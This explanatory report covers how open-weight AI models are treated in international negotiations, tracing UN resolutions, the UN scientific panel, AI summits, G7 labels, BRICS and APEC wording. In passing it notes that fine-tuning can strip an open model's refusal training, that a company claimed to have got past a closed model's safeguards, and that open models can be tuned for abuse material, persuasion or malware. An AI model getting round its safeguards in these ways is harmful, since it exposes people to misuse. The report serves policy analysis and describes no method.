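# Open-source and open-weight AI in international governance negotiations: benefits, risks and the positions of states

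## What is an open-weight model, and what are governments negotiating about it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model without asking the developer. Meta's Llama models from the United States are open-weight, as are DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models from China. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model. Anthropic does not release the weights, and customers send requests to the model over the internet.

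More than half of the foundation models (large general models that others build on) on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to *AI openness*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are now Chinese, and that they trail the best closed American models by a shrinking margin.

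Diplomats care about open-weight models because a government with no AI industry of its own can download a strong model for free and keep it. A criminal group can do the same, and no government can take the model back from either.

### What the weights are, and what a holder can do with them

A language model is a very large network of simple calculating units, and a weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples until the network gives useful output, so the weights hold what the model has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and much of the dispute comes from that difference.

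Anyone with a copy of the model can run it on their own machines, even offline, so a hospital's records or a ministry's files can stay in the building. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

Outside researchers who have the weights can also test the model for flaws for as long as they like and study what happens inside it as it runs. Studying the inside of a closed model requires the developer's permission. But even developers often cannot predict what a model will do, and the weights alone do not show what data it was trained on.

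Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, to adapt it or change its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues list minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as uses. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but run it on their own servers.

Finally, a holder can pass the model on, changed or unchanged. This helped Chinese AI develop. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that many Chinese laboratories built on Meta's Llama and its architecture before they had strong models of their own.

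Distillation, which often comes up in the same debates, means training one model on the outputs of another. It does not require the weights, so anyone who can send a closed model enough requests can try it, and part of that model's ability can end up in an open one. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 thirty-two technology companies and industry bodies defended distillation as a common technique and asked American policymakers not to confuse it with unlawful copying.

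### From closed to open source, and why diplomats blur the terms

Developers can publish more than the weights, and they can attach conditions to what they publish. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, proposed four labels for degrees of openness (G7, 2026). The table lists them alongside closed models, for which the ministers proposed no label.

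| Release | What the public gets | G7 label |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing, or the use of a service | None |
| Open-weight, restricted licence | Weights and the code to run them, with limits on who may use them, where or for what | Weights Available AI |
| Open-weight, open-source licence | Weights and the code to run them, free for any use | Open Weights AI |
| Open-source | Weights, running code, training code, and the training data or, where sharing is impossible, a detailed description of them | Open Source AI |
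| Open-source with open data | All of the above, with the full training data | Open Source AI with Open Data |

Fully open development, in which outsiders help build the model, goes further than the last row of the table. The UN's scientific panel on AI includes it in its comparison of model types and marks it as rare.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Releasing the weights alone is not enough, and most of the models that newspapers and ministers call "open source" are only open-weight by this definition.

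The term "open-source AI" is confusing partly because AI models differ from ordinary software, where publishing the source code lets others rebuild the program. An AI model consists of code, data, documentation and weights, and a developer can open or withhold each of them separately. The OECD's *AI openness*, a primer for policymakers, concludes that a term rooted in software does not fully capture this. Developers also like to use the word "open" for releases that are less open than it implies, because it has a good reputation. The G7 ministers call this "open washing". The vagueness can also be useful to diplomats, because a government can endorse "open-source AI" without settling whether it means a model under a restrictive licence, such as Llama's, or one that anyone could rebuild from scratch.

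How open a model is rated also depends on how a scheme treats its licence. The research project BigScience released its model BLOOM with the weights, data and code, but under a licence that restricts some uses. The scale in the safety report by Bengio and colleagues gives more weight to how much the developer published, and BLOOM is one step from its fully open end. The G7 typology sorts first by licence, so BLOOM would get the lowest of its four labels.

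The licence matters much less for security, because a criminal who has downloaded the weights is unlikely to obey a ban on harmful use. For a security ministry, the important distinction is between closed models and all the others in the table. A scientist who wants to reproduce a result cares more about the distinction between open-weight and open-source models. A treaty clause that covered only models that are open source in the strict sense would miss most of the models the negotiators were worried about.

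### Who has control after a release

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the model, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere or already have one. The developer of a closed model can fix it for every user by changing it on its own servers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. A regulator therefore has its best chance to intervene before publication, when there is least evidence of how people will use the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints.

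The developer also cannot see or stop misuse of a copy running on someone else's computer. A company that runs a closed model can log requests, filter them and shut accounts. An open-weight model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests when it is copied, but fine-tuning can remove it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) treats this as a safety gap between open and closed models that will need closing as open models reach dangerous capabilities. Users get round the safeguards on closed models too, but the developers can respond, if only by switching the model off.

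Governments find the same independence attractive because closed models can be switched off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on two closed Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, covering everywhere outside the United States and all foreigners inside it. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that it would disable both models for all users. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said that foreign governments and companies might conclude that they should not build their future on American AI. Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) discussed the order in the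 context of other countries' growing ambitions for AI sovereignty, meaning a state's ability to choose, run and control the AI it depends on.

No supplier can do this to a government that holds the weights and runs the model on hardware it controls. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on a foreign company's cloud can still lose access to that cloud. Holding the weights also gives a government no claim on the next version. The Stanford researchers see no guarantee that Beijing will keep supporting open-weight development, and a model that nobody updates falls behind quickly.

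The benefits and risks of open-weight models both arise because copies exist outside the developer's control. A company or state that could recall the weights from a criminal could also recall them from a government that relied on them. A rule that applies before publication avoids part of this dilemma, because it limits which models developers can release without affecting those already released.

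### What kinds of text governments write

Negotiations about AI produce texts that differ greatly in formal status, and a reader who mistakes a chairs' summary for an agreement will overestimate how much governments have agreed on.

| Text | How the wording comes about | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution | Delegations negotiate it line by line, then adopt it by consensus or vote | A recommendation to states; binding mainly on the UN's own affairs, such as its budget and bodies |
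| Summit declaration | Officials usually negotiate it line by line before leaders meet | None; a political promise by those who join |
| Ministerial statement | Ministries negotiate it in the same way | None; a political promise in one policy field |
| Chairs' summary | The chairs write it on their own authority | None; no other state has to accept the wording |
| Treaty | Delegations negotiate it line by line, often for years | Binds the states that ratify it |
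| Domestic law with effect abroad | One state, or the European Union, writes it; other states have no vote | Binds the companies and people it covers |

In Resolution 79/325 of 2025, the General Assembly set up the UN's scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both now exist, but the resolution placed no duty on any state concerning the models its companies publish. The Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and produced a Co-Chairs' Summary, which CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* describes as a record of the main discussions and of emerging agreement. The chairs decide what counts as emerging agreement. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) made their own role clear at a separate Geneva meeting a year earlier, presenting their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* as a summary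 "by the co-chairs". A chairs' summary lets a large meeting publish a text even when the participants could never have agreed on every line, but any government can disown a sentence it dislikes.

The G7 ministers likewise call their labels for openness a "non-binding reference". Such texts still have some effect because negotiators like to reuse wording that others have already accepted, so a definition from one forum tends to appear in the next.

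There are few treaties on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened one for signature in 2024. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Such an agreement binds members to the organisation's rules but does not in itself limit the publication of weights.

The rules developers must obey today come mostly from domestic law. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. The American order of June 2026 affected users in every other country within a day, and none of those countries had a say in it.

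### Where the talks take place

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the relevant forums, many of which met within about six weeks of one another in 2026.

- The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, passes resolutions on AI.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, assesses evidence for the UN and makes no policy recommendations.
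- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings those states together with companies, researchers and civil society, and meets next in New York in May 2027; Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its purpose as, among other things, "to discuss international cooperation" and share best practices.
- The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs the yearly AI for Good summit and works on technical standards and testing.
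- The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and India, gather governments and companies.
- The G7 works through both leaders' declarations and ministers' statements.
- The OECD supplies definitions and analysis that other forums borrow.
- Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), in which both China and the United States sit, scheduled a meeting of digital and AI ministers for July 2026 with China as host.
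- BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, addresses AI in its leaders' statements.
- The World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned seat in Shanghai, would give China a forum of its own design.
- Pax Silica, led by the United States, has 24 signatories to a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

### The question behind the talks

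Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use, adapt and govern AI. Open models meet part of this need by giving local developers a finished model to adapt. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries' choice as one between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models.

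The July 2026 industry statement, whose signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, accepts that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes a ban, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks also need capable models and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Several signatories have a commercial interest because they sell the chips or cloud services on which open models run, but that does not determine whether the argument is sound.

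Governments have to decide how to keep the gains in access while limiting releases that no state can recall. The decision depends partly on evidence about how much harm a given release adds and whether poorer countries really build capacity with open models. It also depends on which countries join an agreement, because a single capable developer in a country outside it can publish weights that everyone inside it can download.

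## What do United Nations texts say about open models?

The United Nations has mostly treated open models as a way to spread AI to poorer countries. States also mention risks in two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, but none specific to open models. In the 2025 resolution on the Global Dialogue, they list open models as a topic without mentioning risk in that paragraph. None of these texts requires developers to meet any condition before publishing weights. The UN's scientific panel has described the dangers in more detail, but its members speak for themselves, not for governments.

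### The two resolutions of 2024

A General Assembly resolution has a preamble, in which states "note" or "recognize" points, and numbered paragraphs, in which they "encourage", "call upon" or "decide". Of these verbs, only "decide" settles a matter, and states did not use it about open models in either resolution.

The United States led the first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually known by its number, 78/265. More than fifty states had sponsored the draft by 11 March, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to UN General Assembly records. It mentions open models once, in the fifteenth of seventeen items in paragraph 6. In that item, states encourage research and cooperation to "understand, balance and address the potential benefits and risks"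 of AI's role in closing digital divides, including the "scaling up of digital solutions such as open-source artificial intelligence systems". The item treats open-source AI as an example of something that deserves study, without endorsing it or warning against it.

Other items in the same paragraph deal with safety in general. States encourage testing before deployment, and channels through which users and outsiders can report flaws and misuse so that they can be addressed. The wording also covers open models, but it suits closed ones much better. The preamble divides the life cycle of an AI system into eleven stages, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", and the second resolution repeats the list. These stages fit a product that somebody sells, operates and eventually retires. They do not include publishing the weights, after which no developer can decommission the copies.

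The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, had a different complaint about 78/265. It wanted states to present open research and open source as the best ways to reduce AI's risks, since a broad community could then test and debug the systems. This is a good argument about finding flaws but a weaker one about repairing them, because a corrected version doesn't change the copies people already have, and nobody can debug weights line by line as a programmer debugs software.

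China led the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. In the preamble, states note "the positive benefits of open-source software, open models and open data" in spreading the gains from AI, "as well as the potential risks". In paragraph 7, they encourage one another to weigh benefits against risks as they expand the "responsible use" of digital tools such as open-source AI. They don't define "open models" or "open-source" AI, and the text doesn't show whether they meant the two terms to differ.

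Both passages also contain the phrase "among other methods and business models". This makes open release one option among several, so a government whose companies sell access to closed models could accept the text without giving anything up. Similarly, states encourage technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves a company free to withhold its weights.

The Chinese-led resolution of July is slightly more favourable than the American-led one of March. The March text describes both the benefits and the risks as "potential", while the July text describes the benefits as "positive" and only the risks as potential. One adjective is weak evidence, but the difference fits the subjects of the two resolutions, since the first is about trustworthy AI in general and the second is about helping developing countries use it.

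Neither resolution mentions that a user can remove a model's safeguards or that a release is permanent. The closest wording is a general sentence in both preambles about malicious use of AI "without adequate safeguards". Both resolutions exclude military AI.

### How open models became "digital public goods"

States went furthest in praising open models in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The first version, the zero draft of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, described open-source software, platforms, data, standards and content as "digital public goods", meaning digital resources that anyone can freely use and adapt. It did not list AI models among them, and its chapter on AI did not discuss open release.

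That chapter proposed a fund with a target of 100 million dollars at launch. Among other things, the fund would support computing capacity to "apply existing AI models to localized data sets". This nearly describes fine-tuning, and it requires someone to make the existing models available.

In the final Compact, states added "open artificial intelligence models" to the list of digital public goods. They committed to developing and maintaining such models with companies and civil society, and included them among the resources that capacity-building partnerships should make easier to obtain. The models should be safe and secure, comply with privacy and other applicable law, and do no harm. But the Compact does not make anyone responsible for checking that models meet these conditions, and it is unclear whether a model that anyone can retrain for a harmful purpose satisfies the requirement to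 do no harm.

The Secretary-General's 2020 road map for digital cooperation, which predates the current dispute over open AI models, included them in its definition of digital public goods. A General Assembly resolution on information technology has nearly the same list but uses the more cautious "may include", according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *A UN resolution in favor of ICTs for Sustainable Development*. In 2020 an open AI model was typically a small program for one task, such as recognising crop disease in photographs, and few diplomats had reason to worry about its misuse. By 2024 the term also covered large language models such as Llama and Qwen.

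The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in the same month as the Compact. Its seven recommendations included the scientific panel and the policy dialogue that the UN has since set up. Another was a global fund that would pay for a repository of AI models and for shared computing that developers in poorer countries could use to train and fine-tune models. None of the seven was a rule about publishing weights.

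### How open models entered the Dialogue's mandate

The Compact left the details of the panel and the Dialogue to later talks. The zero draft had made the Dialogue largely about safety. Experts, including staff of government AI safety institutes, were to compare ways of managing risk and promote standards for "non-military AI safety". By the time states adopted resolution 79/325 in August 2025, the Dialogue had become much broader, and open models were on its agenda.

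The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summed up early consultations, did not mention open models. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) did not mention them either. Open models first appear in the third revision and remain in the fourth. The final column of the table shows what the drafters wanted governments to produce after the first Dialogues.

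| Text | Open models | Planned follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February 2025 | No mention | None specified beyond "non-binding outputs" |
| Second revision, June 2025 | Absent from the six topics | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, June 2025 | New seventh topic | Consultations on a separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July 2025 | Same wording | Negotiations on a declaration of common understandings |
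| Adopted text, 26 August 2025 | Same wording, with "AI" spelled out | Consultations to agree on common understandings |

The drafts contain no names, so it is unclear which delegation asked to add open models. In the same revision, the drafters expanded the topic of "capacity gaps" from two words into a long item on AI applications, high-performance computing and skills for developing countries, so the addition was probably part of a push on development.

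Paragraph 4(g) of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) reads, in full, "The development of open-source software, open data and open artificial intelligence models". Tech Policy Press' commentary *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* describes the agenda as "supporting" these things. This is an overstatement, because states agreed only to discuss them.

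Still, the wording is not quite neutral. The topic is the development of open models, not their release, testing or misuse. The opening of paragraph 4 gives the Dialogue the aims of advancing the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) and closing digital divides. The word "risk" appears in the panel's mandate but not in this paragraph. In July 2024 states had put "as well as the potential risks" next to almost the same list of software, models and data. Thirteen months later that clause was gone, although open models had become much more capable.

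Delegates can still discuss risk under paragraph 4(a), on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI, so delegates cannot formally discuss military use of open-weight models, although armies can download them as easily as civilians can.

### Where the Geneva meeting put the topic

Under the resolution, the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. It has a plenary for governments and other participants, a presentation of the panel's report and thematic discussions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. For 2026 these were Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

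The organisers grouped the seven topics into four themes. The United Nations website for the Dialogue lists open models with capacity gaps under "Bridging AI divides: capacity-building, access and digital foundations", and puts safe, secure and trustworthy AI in a different theme with the compatibility of national rules. The website presents the themes as proposals, but *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society groups, describes the same four as the structure of the meeting. The guide also calls open models "open-source AI", a term that in its strict sense would exclude most of them.

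This grouping made open models a question of access before the discussions began. The agenda listed them beside computing power and skills under the discussion on divides, while the discussion on safety included no prompt to consider what happens when a developer publishes weights. Speakers could still raise misuse in the first discussion or open release in the second, but no theme covered the hard problem of how to widen access without permanently releasing something dangerous.

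The outcome looks similar. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) condensed the Co-Chairs' Summary into four areas of "emerging convergence" in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone".
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so investment, cooperation and "access to relevant technologies and resources" are essential.
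- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the AI life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

None of the four areas mentions open models. The closest is the phrase about access to technologies and resources, which could equally mean cheap subscriptions to a closed model. The warning that access alone is not enough applies to open models, since a ministry can download one and still lack the staff and computers to use it.

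Three of the areas match agenda themes fairly closely. Only the half of the safe AI theme about compatible rules has a clear counterpart, in the fourth area. Technical safety, including any checks a developer should make before release, does not appear as a point of convergence.

It is uncertain how much this proves. Governments did not negotiate the summary, which Global Partners Digital thinks reduces its political weight. This also makes a gap in the summary weak evidence of disagreement. The co-chairs may have left a subject out because delegations were divided over it, or because few of them had raised it.

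### What the scientific panel found

The UN's scientific panel addressed open models much more directly. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva meeting opened. The panel's 40 members include two from China and two from the United States, the most the resolution allows from any one country. They describe the report as a broad consensus, in which no member has to endorse every point. The report does not represent the UN's official view.

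In its report, the United Nations panel compares four types of model. The table below gives its ratings.

| Type of model | What is open | Control by third parties | Developer's ability to mitigate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | Maximum, but currently insufficient |
| Open-weight | The final weights | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | The weights and some components needed to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
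| Open development | The whole process of development | Maximum | Almost none |

The big drop in the last column is between proprietary and open-weight models. Once the weights are public, also publishing the data and code does little to change what the developer can do about misuse, but it gives other people more control and lets them reproduce the work. A government that worries mainly about misuse would therefore gain little by discouraging fully open-source releases while tolerating open-weight ones. However, the panel notes that outsiders can retrain the more open types as well as fine-tune them.

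Developers of closed models have the most tools, but the panel still rates the result as insufficient. The table therefore does not support the idea that keeping weights private makes a model safe.

The table is also coarse. It rates what a developer can do, not how much harm is likely, so a small open model for reading medical scans gets the same "almost none" rating as an open model that can attack computer networks. It leaves out what a developer can do before publication, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and what others can do afterwards, such as fixing the software an attacker would target.

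The panel describes the permanence of release as a benefit in one place and a risk in another. Its discussion of the AI divide lists as a "sovereignty advantage" that sensitive data can stay in the country and that the producer "cannot revoke access". A separate box on open-source AI treats the same permanence as a problem of control, because nobody can withdraw a model after its release and malicious users can keep working with it. The panel does not weigh the benefit against the risk. The General Assembly asked it for policy-relevant findings that do not prescribe policy, and judging whose access matters more would come close to prescribing it.

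The panel argues that open models let many developers build on one very expensive training run, which also avoids some of the environmental damage of repeating it. It cites crop-yield prediction and point-of-care medical imaging as uses in the global South. Open models also allow outside audits. Some methods for detecting dishonest behaviour examine a model's internal activity, and independent evaluators can apply them to a closed model only if they get deeper access.

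The panel warns that offenders can fine-tune open models on child sexual abuse material. Small open-source models can also match frontier models at persuading people after fine-tuning, so almost anyone could run a large influence campaign. Malicious users could also generate sophisticated malware automatically. The panel wants researchers to track what AI systems do after release, partly with anonymised usage data from developers, but the developer of an open model may not be able to see how people use downloaded copies.

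The panel uses its own terms loosely. Its table separates open-weight from open-source models, but its box on "open-source artificial intelligence" covers Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek's models, most of which are open-weight by the table's definitions.

That box also contains the closest these UN documents come to a proposal about releasing models. The panel reports that researchers "consistently advocate" rigorously evaluating a model's safety before publishing it, and suggests that bodies like the UN could coordinate global standards to balance open innovation against "harmonized safety benchmarks". It does not specify which models developers should test, who would judge the results or what would happen if a model did badly. Elsewhere the panel says that national security concerns will probably restrict access to the most powerful models anyway. To make other countries less dependent, it suggests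 better access to computing power, regional development and work on neglected languages.

### The next chance to agree on wording

For the Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which was not required for the first. Governments would then agree on the wording themselves instead of leaving it to the co-chairs. Paragraph 4(g) makes open models an eligible subject, but nothing guarantees them a place among the priorities. The drafting history also suggests modest expectations, since negotiators replaced a planned resolution first with a declaration and then with "common understandings".

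What governments agree on will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly can decide at that review whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. The panel's first full report is also due in 2027, and it may publish briefs on single themes before then if it sees a need.

In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to agree to one.

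## What have AI summits, APEC, BRICS and the G7 agreed about open models?

Governments meeting outside the UN have also mostly encouraged open models. In July 2026 the members of APEC, including China and the United States, encouraged support for open-source models with "strong security assurance". This is as close as these groups have come to setting a condition on releasing a model, and it is not binding.

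### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The declaration covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration does not mention open models, although Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 less than four months earlier.

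The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. Neither text has a clause on open models, and China signed neither. The ministers' statement describes the severe risk of a model helping a non-state group to make chemical or biological weapons.

Sixteen companies made separate promises at Seoul. They included Meta, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, which all publish model weights. All sixteen promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from theft, but this no longer applies to weights that a company has published. They also promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a certain threshold. That could prevent a dangerous release if publishing weights counts as deployment, but each company sets its own threshold.

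About sixty signatories, including China, India and the EU, backed the Paris statement of February 2025, which called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". A government could read "open" as downloadable weights or simply as wide access.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement. The British government said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The United States gave no formal explanation, but Vice President JD Vance used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation and ideological bias in AI. According to press reports, the United States also disliked the wording on inclusion and the environment. Neither government's stated objections concerned open models.

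Both returned a year later for the summit in New Delhi. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first of the series in the global South. The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 87 countries, including China, as endorsers, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 endorsers, so a few probably joined later.

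The participants agree in the declaration that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate," can help AI systems to scale, be copied and be adapted across sectors. This is a weak endorsement of open models. An application is a finished product, such as a crop-advice service, and a company can publish its code while keeping the underlying model closed. "Other accessible approaches" could include cheap subscriptions, and "where appropriate" lets each government decide when the sentence applies.

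The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, already contains the same sentence, so the wording was not a last-minute compromise. The rest of the text also changed little before the summit. The final version uses the word "voluntary" ten times, which probably made it easier for the United States to sign. The participants' only comment on danger was that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. In just over two years, the summits had gone from discussing catastrophic harm without mentioning open models to discussing open-source applications and saying little about harm.

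### The OECD, the G20 and BRICS

More than forty governments follow the OECD's AI Principles, which are non-binding recommendations. Since May 2024, the Principles have advised governments to consider investing in "open-source tools and open datasets". This wording describes tools for training or testing models more easily than it describes large models. The G20, which includes China, unlike the OECD, promised at its 2023 summit to maximise AI's benefits while taking account of its risks, but did not mention open models specifically.

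BRICS leaders went further in their July 2025 statement on AI governance, which encourages open-source development and, separately, "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models". They expect openness to build research capacity and let outsiders audit AI systems, so they treat it as a way to improve safety as well as access. They also worry that a few actors could control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and make other countries dependent on them.

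The encouragement applies "in line with national policies and priorities", so a member could promote open models abroad while stopping its own companies from publishing their best weights.

In a later paragraph, the leaders name fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation as misuses of AI. They want developers to design systems so that such misuse can be detected and prevented. Since developers cannot monitor downloaded copies, the leaders are asking for both open models and a safeguard that such models largely lack, and they do not address this conflict.

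### The G7 names some risks of openness

The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct asked developers to consider securing model weights against theft and intrusion. By May 2026, the G7's digital ministers were praising openness and proposing labels for it. They said openness lowers barriers for researchers, offers good value for money, helps adapt AI to particular industries and supports "strategic digital autonomy".

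The G7 ministers also say that governments should assess openness in light of "dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks". "Dual-use" means that the same capability can serve both civilian and military or criminal ends. No other text agreed by governments in this period lists the dangers of openness so directly.

But the ministers deferred the analysis, calling for future work on "potential risks presented by AI that is not fully open", such as malicious use and problems of accountability. Read literally, this phrase covers closed and open-weight models but exempts fully open ones, even though also publishing the training data and code does nothing to stop misuse. The ministers may have meant models that are only partly open, or the unclear wording may be a compromise.

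Outside help probably shaped the balance of the text. The Open Source Initiative spent three months helping to draft it and took part in the negotiations, online and in Paris. But the G7 label for open-source AI is stricter than the initiative's own definition, and lets developers withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The OECD was the other knowledge partner that the ministers singled out, and they cite its paper on the benefits of openness but no matching paper on the risks.

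On the same day, the G7 ministers issued a broader declaration. In its section on secure AI, they warn that malicious actors may use AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The passage on openness does not link these threats to open models and refers only to "the management of possible risks".

The G7 leaders did not take the ministers' work on open source further at their Évian summit in June. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders adopted nine declarations and, on AI, concentrated on children's safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process either. Some participants in a later expert dialogue still counted the ministers' work on open source among the summer's successes.

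### What "strong security assurance" means in the Chengdu texts

APEC calls its 21 members "economies" because Hong Kong and Taiwan are separate members. It works by consensus, so either the United States or China could have blocked the wording that came out of two meetings in Chengdu, China, in July 2026.

Two APEC texts contain the same sentence on open-source AI. After a clause about respecting security, data protection and intellectual property, it encourages members to back open-source models and projects with "strong security assurance through development and deployment". The first text, published by APEC (2026), came from the meeting of digital ministers on 23 July, which China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, chaired. The second, APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), came from the High-Level Forum on AI the next day. The Cyberspace Administration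 of China, which regulates the internet and AI services, hosted the Forum.

The ministers' text around this sentence was more favourable to open source. They noted the important role of "trusted open-source approaches" in the digital economy and encouraged cooperation with open-source communities. The Forum left out both points. It put the shared sentence after praise for "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" and a call for members to consider policies that address risks. The ministers also named specific dangers (data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse of AI), but three paragraphs away from the passage on open source. The Forum wrote only of "risks", though it asked for AI development "that prioritizes security".

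The ministers' statement has more political weight than the Forum's, because the responsible ministers issued it in their own name. According to APEC, the Forum brought together ministers, officials, business leaders and researchers, although it issued its statement on behalf of the member economies. Tanner and colleagues had written in a briefing beforehand that the Forum was expected to produce an "action initiative". It produced a statement with no projects or deadlines on open models.

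APEC's wording on "assurance" is also ambiguous. In engineering, the term means grounds for confidence that a system meets its security requirements, such as test results or an independent review. The Chinese version of the Forum statement uses a phrase closer to "strong measures to safeguard security", and the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests but publishes no tests could claim to meet the Chinese wording, because it has taken a safeguarding measure, but a reader of the English version could fairly ask for evidence.

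"Through development and deployment" is harder to interpret. A company that offers a closed model controls both stages, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model decides how to deploy it and can remove the safeguards first. If the assurance has to cover what those users do, few open-weight models could qualify. If it only has to cover the developer's own work, checking the code for vulnerabilities and protecting the files from tampering might be enough.

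The phrase doesn't commit anyone to either reading. The texts only encourage APEC members to support models that have the assurance, and members can still support models without it. The texts don't define the phrase, provide for a testing body or require reporting. They don't define "open-source" either, although the United States, Canada and Japan belong to both APEC and the G7 and had endorsed the G7 labels less than two months earlier. Most well-known Chinese models are not open source under those labels.

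Negotiators could still make the phrase useful by defining it in a later text. APEC's leaders did not do so when they met in Shenzhen in November. They repeated the ministers' concerns about data breaches, scams and deliberate misuse in their joint outlook, but did not mention open source among their points on innovation. They did not mention it in their separate statement on technology and employment either. They also reaffirmed that APEC's principles are "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building", so even an endorsement by the leaders would not have bound members.

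### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the Paris Call

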